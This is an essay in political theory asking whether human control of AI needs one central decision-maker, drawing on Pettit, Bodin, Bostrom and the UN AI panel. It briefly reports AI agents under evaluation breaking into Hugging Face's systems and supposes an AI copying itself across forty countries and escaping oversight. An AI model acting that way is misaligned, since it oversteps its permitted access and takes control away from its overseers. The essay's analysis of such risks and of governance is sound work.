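The belief that only a single center can keep a society's decisions consistent is more than four hundred years older than the impossibility theorems. The French lawyer Jean Bodin argued for it in 1576, four years after the St Bartholomew's Day massacre, when religious conflict threatened to split France. Thomas Hobbes took up the argument around the time of the English civil war, and Jean-Jacques Rousseau adapted it in the eighteenth century. All three attacked the *mixed constitution*, in which several bodies share power and check one another, as the consuls, the Senate and the popular assemblies did in republican Rome. If they were right, step 4 of the centralization argument has support that doesn't depend on voting theory.

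### One source of law

In *Dispersing Power within the State* (2024), Pettit reconstructs Bodin's argument roughly like this:

1. A state needs laws, and laws are commands.
2. Commands must come from a commander, whom Bodin called the sovereign.
3. The sovereign must be one indivisible person or body, because otherwise the laws might contradict one another.
4. The sovereign cannot be subject to the laws, since nobody can command himself, or to any other power in the state.

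As a young scholar, Bodin belonged to a group that studied the ancient Roman legal texts, which lawyers across Europe treated as authoritative. The group argued that these texts came from very different periods and were inconsistent with one another.

Hobbes and Rousseau mostly mocked the idea of divided sovereignty. Hobbes wrote that if a king and two assemblies all claimed to represent the people, the result would be "three persons, and three sovereigns". He compared such a state to a man with another man growing out of each side. Rousseau compared defenders of divided sovereignty to conjurors who pretend to cut up a child, throw the pieces into the air and catch the child whole.

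Bodin and Hobbes preferred monarchy, but they also accepted a council of aristocrats or an assembly of all the citizens as sovereign. Rousseau accepted only the assembly.

Stable states that seemed to have mixed constitutions were awkward for this theory. Bodin argued that Rome had really been a democracy and that Venice was an aristocracy. Eighteenth-century Britain was harder to reclassify, because the king, the Lords and the Commons could each block a law. Montesquieu, who admired the arrangement, thought this forced them "to move in concert". The framers of the US Constitution copied much of it. So states with divided governments were making workable laws long before anyone had a good answer to Bodin's third step.

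### Why a majority assembly fails the same test

Bodin, Hobbes and Rousseau rejected the mixed constitution because it might produce contradictory laws. They assumed that an assembly could act as one body by taking majority votes. Pettit's *Popular Sovereignty and Constitutional Democracy* (2021) uses the discursive dilemma to argue that an assembly that decides every question by majority can also contradict itself, as the three judges did.

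Rousseau's conditions for his assembly would not prevent the discursive dilemma. He wanted citizens to be well informed, avoid factions, think only of the common good and vote only on general laws. The judges in the contract case could have met all of his standards for voters and still have disagreed about the facts in the way that made their majority judgments inconsistent. General laws are also logically connected, so an assembly that votes only on them can still reach inconsistent decisions.

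Bodin might have replied that his sovereign is not bound by its own past laws. The assembly could treat each new law as repealing any older law that conflicts with it, and courts apply a similar rule to statutes. The rule works well when two laws conflict. But suppose an assembly divided like the public in the vote on release accepts P (control), then accepts Q (shared benefits), and finally rejects R (release). The latest vote stands, so there is no release. But the rule doesn't determine whether the assembly has withdrawn its acceptance of P or of Q, since withdrawing either would remove the inconsistency.

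Some modern populists have a better way to get consistency from one center: they would give all power to an elected leader or party. Pettit concedes that this can avoid the dilemma, because voters choose a party instead of answering connected questions, and the party can keep its own program consistent. He objects instead that every country has lasting ethnic, religious or economic minorities, and a party that can win without them has little reason to listen to them. So a single center can provide consistency, with some loss of fairness, but Bodin needed to show that only a single center can provide it.

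### A sovereign made of several bodies

In *The State* (2023), Pettit agrees with Bodin that a state's laws must fit together and that a state needs a supreme authority, but he denies that this authority has to be one of the bodies inside the state.

Pettit borrows an analogy from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A visitor to Oxford tours all the colleges and then asks to see the university. The visitor has mistaken the university for one more college, when it consists of the colleges working together under common rules for admitting, teaching and examining students. Pettit argues that the sovereign in a polycentric state likewise consists of the legislature, the executive, the courts and the citizens working together under a constitution. No single member can overrule this system, and the system can change any of its laws by following its own procedures.

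The analogy shows how several bodies can make up one, but not how they avoid contradicting one another. Pettit's *The Elusive Sovereign* (2019), a lecture handout, lists three requirements for avoiding this. The bodies must not work against each other, must be able to avoid or repair general inconsistencies in the law, and should interpret the law uniformly. Courts do much to meet these requirements.

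Suppose a country's constitution requires regulators to permit any AI system that people can control and whose benefits will be widely shared. Its parliament, divided like the public in the vote on release, finds by majority vote that a new system meets both conditions, but another majority votes to ban it. Regulators are now required both to permit the system and to block it. The makers sue, and a court strikes down the ban, leaving only the requirement to permit the system. If parliament still objects to release, it can reconsider its findings or begin to amend the constitution. The court has restored consistency without taking over the general power to decide which AI systems are safe.

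Courts don't catch every contradiction, however. They usually have several judges, who can fall into the discursive dilemma themselves, as the US Supreme Court sometimes has. A polycentric state can therefore repair many contradictions but cannot guarantee that none will occur. This falls short of the standard in the impossibility theorems, but Bodin's king would also have fallen short unless he never contradicted himself.

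Some legal philosophers think we should drop the idea of a sovereign altogether. H. L. A. Hart argued that a legal system needs only rules that people generally accept, including rules about who may make and change the others. Zurn (2024), in *Philip Pettit*, a review of *The State*, finds Hart's criticism convincing and Pettit's sovereign unnecessary. This disagreement hardly matters for the centralization argument, because on both Hart's and Pettit's views, several bodies that follow shared rules can produce coherent law even if none of them is supreme.

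Dividing power does not by itself make a government responsive. Pettit points out that a one-party state could consist of many bodies that check one another, and the party would still dominate everyone else. He thinks we can identify the state with its people only if they share more or less equally in controlling it. They need equal votes and equal chances to stand for office, ways to challenge officials in the courts and in the streets, and some power over the constitution. A government can be centralized or unresponsive without being both, although Step 4 treats the two as a pair.

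### Who authorizes the system, and who decides last

Two critics in a symposium on *The State* raised objections that would matter even more for a world body than for a country. Miguel Vatter asked where a mixed constitution gets its authority over the people who make the laws. Pettit replies that if Vatter is asking what citizens gain from the arrangement, they gain protection from officials who would otherwise abuse their power. If Vatter is asking whether justice obliges citizens to accept it, Pettit says that depends on whether it treats them fairly and on how it came about. They would have no such obligation if a colonial power had imposed the constitution on them.

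This answer is reasonable for people who already live under a constitution. It helps less with founding a new institution, because a good reason to want a world body does not give anyone the right to set one up. In 1787, for example, the Americans replaced their first constitution by means it did not allow. Pettit suggests that we can credit such a change to the whole people if most of them could have opposed it without serious risk but did not. Many of the world's people cannot safely oppose their own governments, so their silence about a global AI authority would give us very little reason to credit it to them.

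Tongdong Bai worries that some institution must always have the final say. He cites the scholar Lv Simian's argument that if several institutions check one another, nothing stops them from abusing the law, and nothing ever gets settled. On this view, when a divided state does settle things, one of its institutions must secretly be supreme.

Pettit replies with the example of a state made up of two committees, one that can propose laws and another that can decide whether a proposal becomes law. He doesn't see why either would have to be the ultimate decider.

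To make the example more convincing, suppose the law currently bans a new AI system, and the committees disagree about how long its makers should test it before release.

| | Proposing committee | Deciding committee |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | release after 1 year | release after 3 years |
| Second choice | release after 2 years | release after 2 years |
| Third choice | release after 3 years | no release |
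| Last choice | no release | release after 1 year |

The proposing committee knows that the deciding committee would reject a one-year test, so it proposes a two-year test. The deciding committee accepts because it prefers this to the ban. Neither committee gets its first choice. If they swapped powers, the result would be a three-year test. The deciding committee votes last, but it can choose only between the existing law and the other committee's proposal.

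Bai's objection is stronger when the committees disagree about what a law means. Suppose the new law requires two years of testing, and the committees then dispute whether a trial with a million paying customers counts as testing. Neither can settle this by proposing or by deciding. They need something like a court, which will then have the last word on that dispute.

A body that has the last word need not keep it forever. In 1895 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax, and in 1913 a constitutional amendment allowed one. Different bodies had the last word at different times, which fits Pettit's picture better than Bai's. But this reply works only if there is time to correct a mistake, and no later amendment could take back a dangerous AI system that a court had wrongly allowed its makers to release. When a decision is irreversible, whoever decides last before it takes effect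 is the ultimate decider. A careful constitution would require several bodies to consent to such decisions, so that none could make the mistake alone.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt held a more extreme version of Bai's view. He thought the sovereign is whoever decides when the normal rules no longer apply. Pettit replies that a divided constitution may not give anyone this power, and that someone who takes it anyway has carried out a coup and isn't a hidden sovereign.

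### Gridlock

A divided government may avoid contradicting itself only because it never decides anything. Hobbes warned that "powers divided mutually destroy each other", and critics of the United States today make a similar complaint. Pettit admits the country has serious problems with polarization, lobbying and gridlock, but argues that they come from dividing power too much. He compares the United States with Australia, which he calls only moderately polycentric.

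American voters elect the president and Congress separately. Either house can reject a bill, the president can veto it, and legislators are free to vote against their own party. In Australia, voters elect the legislators, who choose the prime minister. The governing party's legislators have to keep supporting the prime minister or risk bringing down the government, so they usually vote together. Australia still has independent courts, an independent central bank and electoral commission, and a Senate that the government might not control.

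Pettit thinks this difference affects both lobbying and voting. An American lobby that wants to stop a bill may need to win over only a few legislators, and sometimes just one, whereas an Australian lobby has to persuade a minister or a whole party. Australians have a reason to vote on policy because a party there can promise a program and then carry it out. An American party cannot make that promise credibly, so its voters are more likely to support it the way fans support a team.

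He calls these suggestions tentative, especially the one about polarization, and the caution is justified. Zurn complains that Pettit makes claims in *The State* about presidential and parliamentary systems without consulting the political science that compares them. The two countries also differ in other ways that could explain the contrast. For example, Australia makes voting compulsory, and Pettit suggests that compulsory voting might reduce the influence of wealth in American politics.

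Australia has also had a severe deadlock. In 1975 the opposition used its control of the Senate to hold up the government's budget, and the prime minister, Gough Whitlam, would not call a general election. The governor-general, who represents the monarch and whose role had been almost entirely ceremonial, dismissed him. This seems to support Schmitt and Bai, because a single official was able to decide when the ordinary rules had failed. But he did not rule the country himself. Voters chose the next government in an election about a month later.

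Gridlock can favor the release of AI systems, because checks and balances make it hard for a government to act, while a company doesn't need to pass a law to release a system. Suppose the two committees start from a law that allows immediate release, and the proposing committee is happy with it. That committee proposes nothing, so the deciding committee cannot change the law. Divided power protects people from bad laws about AI, but it protects them from bad AI systems only if the law already forbids release without approval, and a divided government may find it difficult to pass such a law.

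### A single agency for the world

The dispute over centralized decisions also arises for the world as a whole. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom defines a *singleton* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could control major features of its domain, such as taxation.

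Bostrom's term "singleton" covers more than world governments. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could also arise without any central office, if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to share the same basic values. Or a moral code that required its followers to treat one another better than outsiders could spread to everyone, because the more people followed it, the more others would gain by joining. If the code were detailed enough to coordinate what people did across the world, Bostrom would count the result as a singleton. He writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain many independent groups with different aims, as a liberal democracy does.

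Shared values are not enough for humanity to control AI without a world government, as the vote on release shows. Everyone there accepts the same standard for release, but the majority views still contradict one another because people disagree about the facts. A code meant to guide humanity's decisions on AI would also have to specify how to combine people's judgments, and everyone would have to apply that part in the same way.

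Bostrom wants a singleton mainly because it could solve problems that separate states may be unable to solve, such as dangerous arms races. He thinks it more likely than not that one will eventually form. But he warns that if a singleton went bad, a whole civilization would go bad with it. When a country adopts a ruinous policy today, its people can emigrate, its neighbors can overtake it, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. A bad singleton would leave people none of these remedies, and new surveillance technology might make it permanent. These dangers are a good argument for dividing power inside a singleton. Bostrom's definition allows this, provided that the "agency at the highest level" can be a whole system, as it is for Pettit.

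The political scientist Alexander Wendt predicts a narrower institution in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003): a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. He argues that technology keeps making war more destructive, and that people and states will keep fighting for recognition until they live under a common authority that recognizes them. In a 2015 talk, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, he cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political units 5,000 years ago. It now has fewer than 200, though he acknowledges that the number has risen since the Second World War.

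The claim of inevitability is the weakest part of this argument. A trend can stop, and Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that very little in human life besides death is beyond human choice. Pettit also expects the system of separate states to last, barring a catastrophe. In an excerpt from *The State* in *Princeton Alumni Weekly*, he writes that no state is strong enough to eliminate the others, and that peoples probably distrust one another too much to agree on a global government.

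Wendt thinks a world state could be small and quite decentralized, a view that does not depend on his prediction. Countries would keep control of education, taxes and culture, and could even keep their own armies, much as each American state has its own police and National Guard. They would give up only the right to decide for themselves when to use force. A common body, perhaps a stronger United Nations, would make that decision.

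A similar division could work for AI. Countries could keep their own companies, regulators and laws, and give up only the right to decide alone about the most dangerous systems. But Wendt says that the common body needs power as well as authority, which limits how decentralized this could be. If the body refused to approve an AI system and a country with a large army released the system anyway, the other countries would have to be willing and able to respond.

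Wendt also accepts Schmitt's idea that sovereignty belongs to whoever decides when the rules give no clear answer. His world state would therefore need a final decider on questions of force, though Pettit would deny that every state needs one. Two bodies could still share that decision, as Pettit's committees share lawmaking, so the decider would not have to be one person or one council.

### What a divided world is missing

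Pettit's argument concerns single states, and it relies on institutions that turn competing bodies into one system. At the global level, these institutions are missing or incomplete, so the world is further from his model than its many independent centers of power may make it seem.

A state can escape a lawsuit by refusing to recognize the court, which a citizen or company normally cannot do. The International Court of Justice may decide a dispute only if the states involved have consented, and fewer than half of the world's states have accepted its jurisdiction in advance. Wendt points out that each state is still the judge in its own case on questions of national security. If one country claimed that another had broken a treaty by releasing an AI system, there might be no court that could hear the complaint.

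International law does have some rules for settling conflicts between treaties. The Charter of the United Nations takes priority over other treaties, and when the same states sign two treaties on one subject, the later one usually prevails. These rules work less well when the treaties have different members. Suppose a country joins one AI treaty that requires it to share the details of its most powerful systems with all members, and later joins another, with different members, that forbids it to share them with outsiders. It can't comply with both. If two rules within a state conflicted this way, a high court could strike one down, but the country may have to choose which treaty to break.

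Enforcement is weaker still. The UN Security Council can enforce the International Court's judgments, but any of its five permanent members can veto this. In 1986 the Court ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua and laying mines in its harbors. The United States then vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply.

States have built working legal systems for particular subjects without a world sovereign. The strict Hobbesian view that *Exorcising Hobbes's Ghost* describes therefore goes too far in holding that law cannot exist without a sovereign who has overwhelming force, and so that relations between states are lawless. The World Trade Organization, founded in 1995, required its members to accept its procedure for settling trade disputes. A country that lost a case could appeal to a standing body of seven judges. If it lost again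 and still did not comply, the organization could authorize the winning country to enforce the ruling by imposing its own trade penalties.

This is close to what a polycentric system for controlling AI would need. But the trade system also shows how easily one powerful member can disable such an arrangement. New judges could take office only if no member objected, and the United States blocked appointments for several years. In December 2019, the appeals body was left with too few judges to hear new cases. After that, a country that lost a dispute could keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it, because the appeals body could not hear the case.

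## Whether humanity is one agent, and whether control requires it

A group can be an agent without courts or an army. Pettit counts churches, trade unions and social clubs as group agents, and few of them could force anyone to do anything. The weakness of international law therefore doesn't settle whether humanity is an agent or could become one. If humanity can't be an agent, then either people will never control AI, or step 1 of the centralization argument is wrong and people can control AI without acting as one agent.

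### Pettit's tests applied to humanity

In Pettit's account, a group agent has purposes that it pursues as circumstances change, members who go along with its procedures, and a voice that settles what the group wants and believes. A group with all three can also make commitments, which most groups need to do because others have to rely on them.

We can test whether humanity has purposes of this kind by asking what it would do in a situation nobody has planned for. Suppose an AI system copies itself to data centers in forty countries. A large company that found the system on its computers would have someone whose job was to respond, and a way of deciding what to do if the response failed. The forty governments would each act too, and many would call one another, but nothing about how humanity is organized determines what they would agree on.

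The eradication of smallpox may be the best counterexample, because it is natural to say that humanity did it. Health workers in dozens of countries had wiped out the disease by 1977, with help from both the United States and the Soviet Union. But the World Health Organization, a group agent whose members are states and whose purpose is health, planned the campaign. The campaign's success tells us very little about what humanity as a whole would do about an AI system that had escaped control.

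Members can acquiesce in a group's plans without liking them. A worker who takes a job only to avoid starving still acquiesces in the company's plans. But Pettit thinks that people can form an agent only if they foresee, at least roughly, that they are contributing to what the group does, whereas ants and bees can form one without understanding what the colony is doing. By this standard, the world economy has not made humanity one agent. It feeds billions of people, and ships take new routes when a war closes a canal, but nobody in it is going along with a plan of humanity's. People could do so indirectly if their states joined a world body that made such plans, much as a subsidiary's staff help to carry out the parent company's plans.

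Humanity is furthest from meeting the requirement that a group have a voice. Pettit takes from Hobbes the idea that a spokesperson's words make it true that the group thinks something, because the members have agreed to act on those words. The spokesperson is not reporting what the group already thinks. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, opens with UN Secretary-General António Guterres asking "whether we will govern this transformation together – or let it govern us". But if he announced tomorrow that "we" had decided to halt the development of AI, nobody would have decided anything. A perfectly accurate poll of the world's people would not be a voice in this sense either, because it would only report what they already think.

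In Pettit's account of commitment, someone who pledges to do something gives up two excuses in advance for not doing it. She can't later excuse herself by saying that she misread her own mind or that she changed it. Groups can also pledge their intentions, but not their beliefs, which have to follow the evidence. A company that breaks a promise loses customers, and a state loses allies, but humanity has no outsiders to make promises to. It could make them only to its own members or to later generations, and later generations couldn't complain in time.

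### Speaking for humanity

Some philosophers find it useful to think of humanity as an agent anyway. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord asks what humanity would do about the risks to its survival if it were coordinated and wise. He compares it to an adolescent, powerful but impatient and careless, and suggests that a civilization can have or lack virtues such as prudence. Ord admits that this idealization hides people's disunity, but it helps to reveal mistakes that nobody in particular is making. It may be sensible for each government to spend little on preventing human extinction, because most of the benefit would go to foreigners and people not yet born, but the total may still be far too small for a species that wants to survive.

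In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010), Bill Wringe argues that the world's population as a whole can have obligations, such as meeting everyone's basic needs. He holds that a group can have an obligation without being an agent, as long as the obligation directs the actions of people who are agents. This is his reply to the objection that only agents can have obligations and humanity isn't one. On this view, controlling AI could be humanity's responsibility even if states, companies and individuals always did the controlling. They might have to build an institution through which humanity could act, but only if they couldn't control AI without one.

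Any claim to speak for humanity is made by a particular person or group, who may misuse it. The jurist Carl Schmitt, who defined the sovereign as whoever decides when normal rules no longer apply, wrote that whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat. He meant that a state can claim to fight for humanity in order to treat its enemies as less than human. Schmitt joined the Nazi party, so his judgment about who is cheating is hard to trust, but the risk is real. A company, for example, can announce that it is building AI for the benefit of humanity after consulting no more than a few hundred people.

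Ord and Wringe give reasons to call humanity a potential agent at most, but people who don't form an agent can still do a good deal together by following norms. Each person keeps to a norm because they know the others expect it, and Pettit points out that anyone who doesn't object to such a norm in effect commits to it. For example, when two ships meet head-on at sea, each captain turns to starboard, whatever flags the ships fly, and nobody needs to act for humanity. Norms like this work well for situations that come up often, but they give little guidance on a kind of AI system that has never existed before. A people with a state can use it to answer a question that nobody has asked before.

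### The United Nations' panel and Dialogue

The nearest thing to a common human institution for AI is a pair of bodies at the United Nations. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote that August, created both. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts review existing research and report on it every year. They serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies and others discuss it.

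Both were operating by late 2026. On 1 July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, which warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities. A few days later, delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The panel then studied an incident from that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concludes that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents even today. It also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a local failure could spread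 across borders.

These findings are not binding. The resolution calls for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can warn that people are losing control of AI agents but can't tell a government to stop a release. In terms of the vote on release, the panel can give an opinion on P (control), but no one at the UN decides R (release), and the companies and governments that do may ignore the panel. Both bodies must also leave out military AI, so they could discuss a hospital's use of a system but not an army's use of the same system.

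A group that divides its premises among specialists and derives its decision from their answers can do something that every member opposes. The UN avoids this because it never derives a decision, but this exposes it to the opposite failure, in which every government accepts the panel's doubts about human control of AI and still permits releases that make sense only if people are in control.

Binding findings would prevent this, but 40 people would then settle P for the whole world, and governments would fight harder over who the 40 were. The United States has already challenged the appointments by requesting a recorded vote in February 2026, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. It lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side, Newsday reported. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of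 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels need both scientific independence and political legitimacy, and lose authority when they fail to balance the two. A milder rule might be enough, under which governments could depart from the panel's findings as long as they published their reasons. Anyone could then check whether their decisions were consistent with their beliefs.

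The Dialogue has no voice of the kind Pettit describes. Its co-chairs' summary reports the opinions they heard but doesn't create any, and it may overstate how much participants agreed. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the summary listed respect for human rights among four areas of "emerging convergence". Yet EJIL: Talk! found that the joint statement by the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, didn't mention human rights once, while the European Union, Australia and Uruguay stressed them. The omission doesn't imply opposition, but it is a weak basis for attributing a shared view to humanity. According to the EJIL: Talk! article, the Dialogue was most likely to produce commitments on wider access to AI.

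In late November 2026, one of the Assembly's committees voted on a Russian draft about the UN's role in discussions of AI. It passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The opponents had different reasons. The United States said the draft favored particular technologies, the European Union said it tried to influence a separate UN process too early, and Canada's objections were mainly about procedure. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Dialogue. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December, as Sputnik's *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026), a report by Russia's state news agency, explains. (Sputnik counts 42 abstentions.)

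These votes give each state equal weight, regardless of population. The next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will have one co-chair from South Korea and one from Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 inhabitants. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that the new co-chairs have a harder task than their predecessors, because they must also get governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". Such agreement would be a small step towards joint answers. For now, the world's group agents remain separate, though the two bodies give them a shared set of facts and a forum for debate.

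### Influence without anyone steering

People have nevertheless greatly influenced their economies, cultures and governments without ever acting as one agent. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how this was possible and why AI could end that influence.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that large social systems serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people's work and thought, which creates an incentive to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content, even when nobody demands it. They think we underrate this dependence because we have never seen a society without it.

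Their example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, truck drivers and baristas, mostly looking after their own interests, make it possible for a customer to buy one. The customer can pay because someone values her work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labor for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People therefore do most of the producing and buying, and the economy largely makes what they want, though no one is in charge of it.

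If AI systems do the work more cheaply, workers lose their income, and the economy produces for whoever has money instead. A state funded by taxes on AI companies likewise has less reason to listen to citizens whose labor it no longer needs. Each loss makes the others harder to resist, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and on changing public opinion. People could still be rich for a while. In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live well on dividends or state payments but make fewer and fewer of the decisions. In the worse version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford basic necessities.

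No AI system has to rebel for this to happen, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each system do what its designers intend is not enough. They also write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

This argument is about the future, and its main premise is hard to test. Countries that rely on oil revenue offer a rough comparison, since their governments have less need for taxes from citizens. Many are autocracies, as we would expect if the argument is right. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one and saves much of the revenue for its citizens. Institutions built while a government needed its people can apparently outlast some of that need, though Norway still depends on its people to run everything else.

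*Gradual Disempowerment* counts against step 1 as a claim about the past, because people kept their influence for centuries without a common agent. It somewhat strengthens step 1 as a claim about the future. If institutions stop depending on people, people will have to work deliberately to keep the influence they used to have automatically. They could still do this in many separate places, for example by giving citizens shares in AI companies or reserving certain decisions for humans. But a company or country that keeps people involved may lose to competitors that don't.

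### Control without a common decision

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as people having no reliable way to direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Directing a system may require a common purpose, but constraining or stopping it often doesn't. For example, if three governments can each cut off a system's electricity, any one of them can stop it without the others' agreement.

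Agreed limits work in a similar way. Suppose one government fears AI systems that write computer viruses, another fears systems that design germs, and a third fears systems that copy themselves. They can agree to ban all three without sharing each other's fears, so it doesn't matter whether their combined opinions about AI are consistent. Bans are also less likely to conflict than other decisions, because people can usually obey all of them by doing nothing. The exception is when doing nothing is harmful, such as when hospitals already depend on a system that one government wants to ban. And if every government can add to the list of bans, it may grow until it forbids almost everything.

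Another approach is to let someone else make the decision, provided that people can challenge it. Pettit's theory of freedom suggests this approach, because it treats people as unfree when someone has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it. If a bank's AI system denies a woman a loan, she can appeal, a newspaper can publish the system's error rate, and a court can order the bank to fix the system, even if the public has no collective view about AI in banking.

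Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that this kind of control assumes people have roughly the same abilities as whoever makes the decisions, because to challenge a decision they must be able to tell when it is arbitrary. Rost examines an imaginary superintelligent AI system with limited powers of government and finds that safeguards which normally back one another up would weaken together, because they all depend on the same human capacity for oversight. If no judge, journalist or regulator could follow the system's reasoning, having many of them would hardly help. The AI systems that banks use today are not like the one Rost imagines, but the argument is a reason to doubt that dispersed checks will always be enough.

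Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, proposes in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) that AI could help people settle conflicts directly. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people could bargain their way to an efficient solution to problems such as noise and pollution if bargaining cost nothing. Bargaining usually costs too much, but Krier suggests that everyone could have an AI agent that knows what they care about and negotiates for them at almost no cost.

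Suppose a company would gain $5 million by running a noisy data center at night, and each of 10,000 neighbors would put up with the noise for $300. Compensating the neighbors would take $3 million, leaving $2 million to share. If negotiating with each neighbor cost $500, the total would be $5 million, more than the deal is worth, and there would be no deal. If AI agents could negotiate for $1 per neighbor, the total would be only $10,000, and the company and its neighbors could reach a deal without the town voting on how much noise is acceptable.

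Bargaining has limits, however. If the company needed every neighbor's consent, the last one to sign could demand most of the $2 million. The outcome also depends on whether the company starts with a right to make noise or the neighbors with a right to silence, and somebody has to decide that first. Krier keeps a role for governments in setting and enforcing such rules. The limits are more serious for the most dangerous AI systems, because eight billion people would have to agree to the deal, and the people with the most at stake may not have been born.

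### Where separate decisions fail

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, for useful inventions, or gray, for mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Then a few people in a million who wanted to destroy a city would be enough to destroy civilization, and neither bargaining nor public criticism would stop them. Bostrom argues that only very effective policing and global governance could, and he acknowledges how dangerous such powers would be. No one knows whether any AI technology is a black ball, but a system that could help any buyer design a deadly virus would come close.

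The danger exists even if no one is malicious. Suppose twenty companies can each release the same kind of system, and releasing it would be a disaster. Each company has a 95% chance of realizing this, and their mistakes are independent. If any company can release the system alone, the chance of disaster is 64%. If a release needs the support of at least two companies, the chance drops to 26%, and if it needs three, to 8%. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. In this example, a little joint decision-making reduces the risk a lot without requiring the twenty companies to become one.

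Races are different, because everyone may understand the danger. The table shows the results for two countries that can each test a new AI system for a year or skip the tests. Higher numbers are better, and country A's result comes first.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A skips | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each country gets a better result by skipping, whatever the other does. So both skip and get 2, although each would get 3 if both tested. Neither country has made a mistake or contradicted itself, so this is not a discursive dilemma, and combining their judgments in a better way would not help. But if a treaty imposed a penalty worth 2 on any country that skipped, each would do better by testing, whatever the other did. The two countries would still be separate agents with their own opinions about AI. They would need only a shared rule, inspectors who could detect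 violations, and a way to enforce the penalty.

AI systems that loyally serve their users can create the same trap across a whole economy. Suppose 1,000 companies each pay $1 million in wages, and their workers spend it evenly among all the companies. An AI system could do the work of one company's staff for $200,000. If one company replaces its staff, it saves $800,000 and loses only $1,000 in sales to its former workers, so its AI adviser rightly recommends the change. If all 1,000 companies follow the same advice, each saves $800,000 but loses $1 million in sales. The companies and their workers all end up worse off, even though every adviser served its client honestly.

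The companies could recover if someone else's spending replaced the workers', which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear. The new spending might come from businesses that AI systems run for their own purposes, and the economy might then thrive while producing less and less for people. Humanity would not control the result, even though each person controlled their own AI system.

### Which decisions need a joint answer

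Rost suggests a test based on the principle of subsidiarity, which political theorists use to divide powers between local and higher authorities. A higher authority should take over a decision only if lower ones have demonstrably failed to handle it, and only as far as that failure requires. For AI, the most important considerations are whether one party's choice can defeat everyone else's and whether people can reverse a mistake.

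| Decision | Does it need a joint answer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI tutor a school uses | No | The school can switch, and others can learn from its mistake. |
| Whether AI may decide on loans or benefits | No | Countries can try different rules, and people can challenge bad decisions. |
| What counts as a serious AI incident | A shared definition helps | Warnings travel better if everyone describes incidents the same way. |
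| Whether to publish a model that could help someone kill millions | Yes | Anyone can copy it, and nobody can take it back. |
| Whether to skip safety tests in a race | Yes, among those racing | Each side has a reason to skip if the other might. |
| Whether to shut down a system that runs in many countries | Yes | One country that keeps it running can undo the others' work. |
| How much income and power people keep as AI does more work | Partly | Countries can choose for themselves until competition punishes the ones that protect people. |

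Step 1 is therefore false as a general claim, because most decisions about AI do not need a joint answer. When one is needed, the parties have to agree on what to do, but they can disagree about why. In the vote on release, if anyone could copy the system once it was released, humanity would need a joint answer on R but not on P or Q, so governments could still disagree about whether people would have been able to control it.

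This works for a single decision, but AI companies constantly release new systems. Governments could hardly negotiate over each one separately, so they would want a standing body with a published standard, and its decisions would have to be consistent with that standard and with one another. Such a body would be a group agent for one subject. States have built something like this under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. Its members can vote by qualified majority to tighten limits on chemicals they already regulate, and the new limits bind even those who voted against them. The members have not merged their foreign policies or their views on anything else. A similar body for the most dangerous AI systems would face the discursive dilemma, but only on a few questions. It would also be harder to run, because the chemical industry could sell substitutes for ozone-destroying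 chemicals, whereas a government that believes AI will decide the next war may not think anything can replace it.

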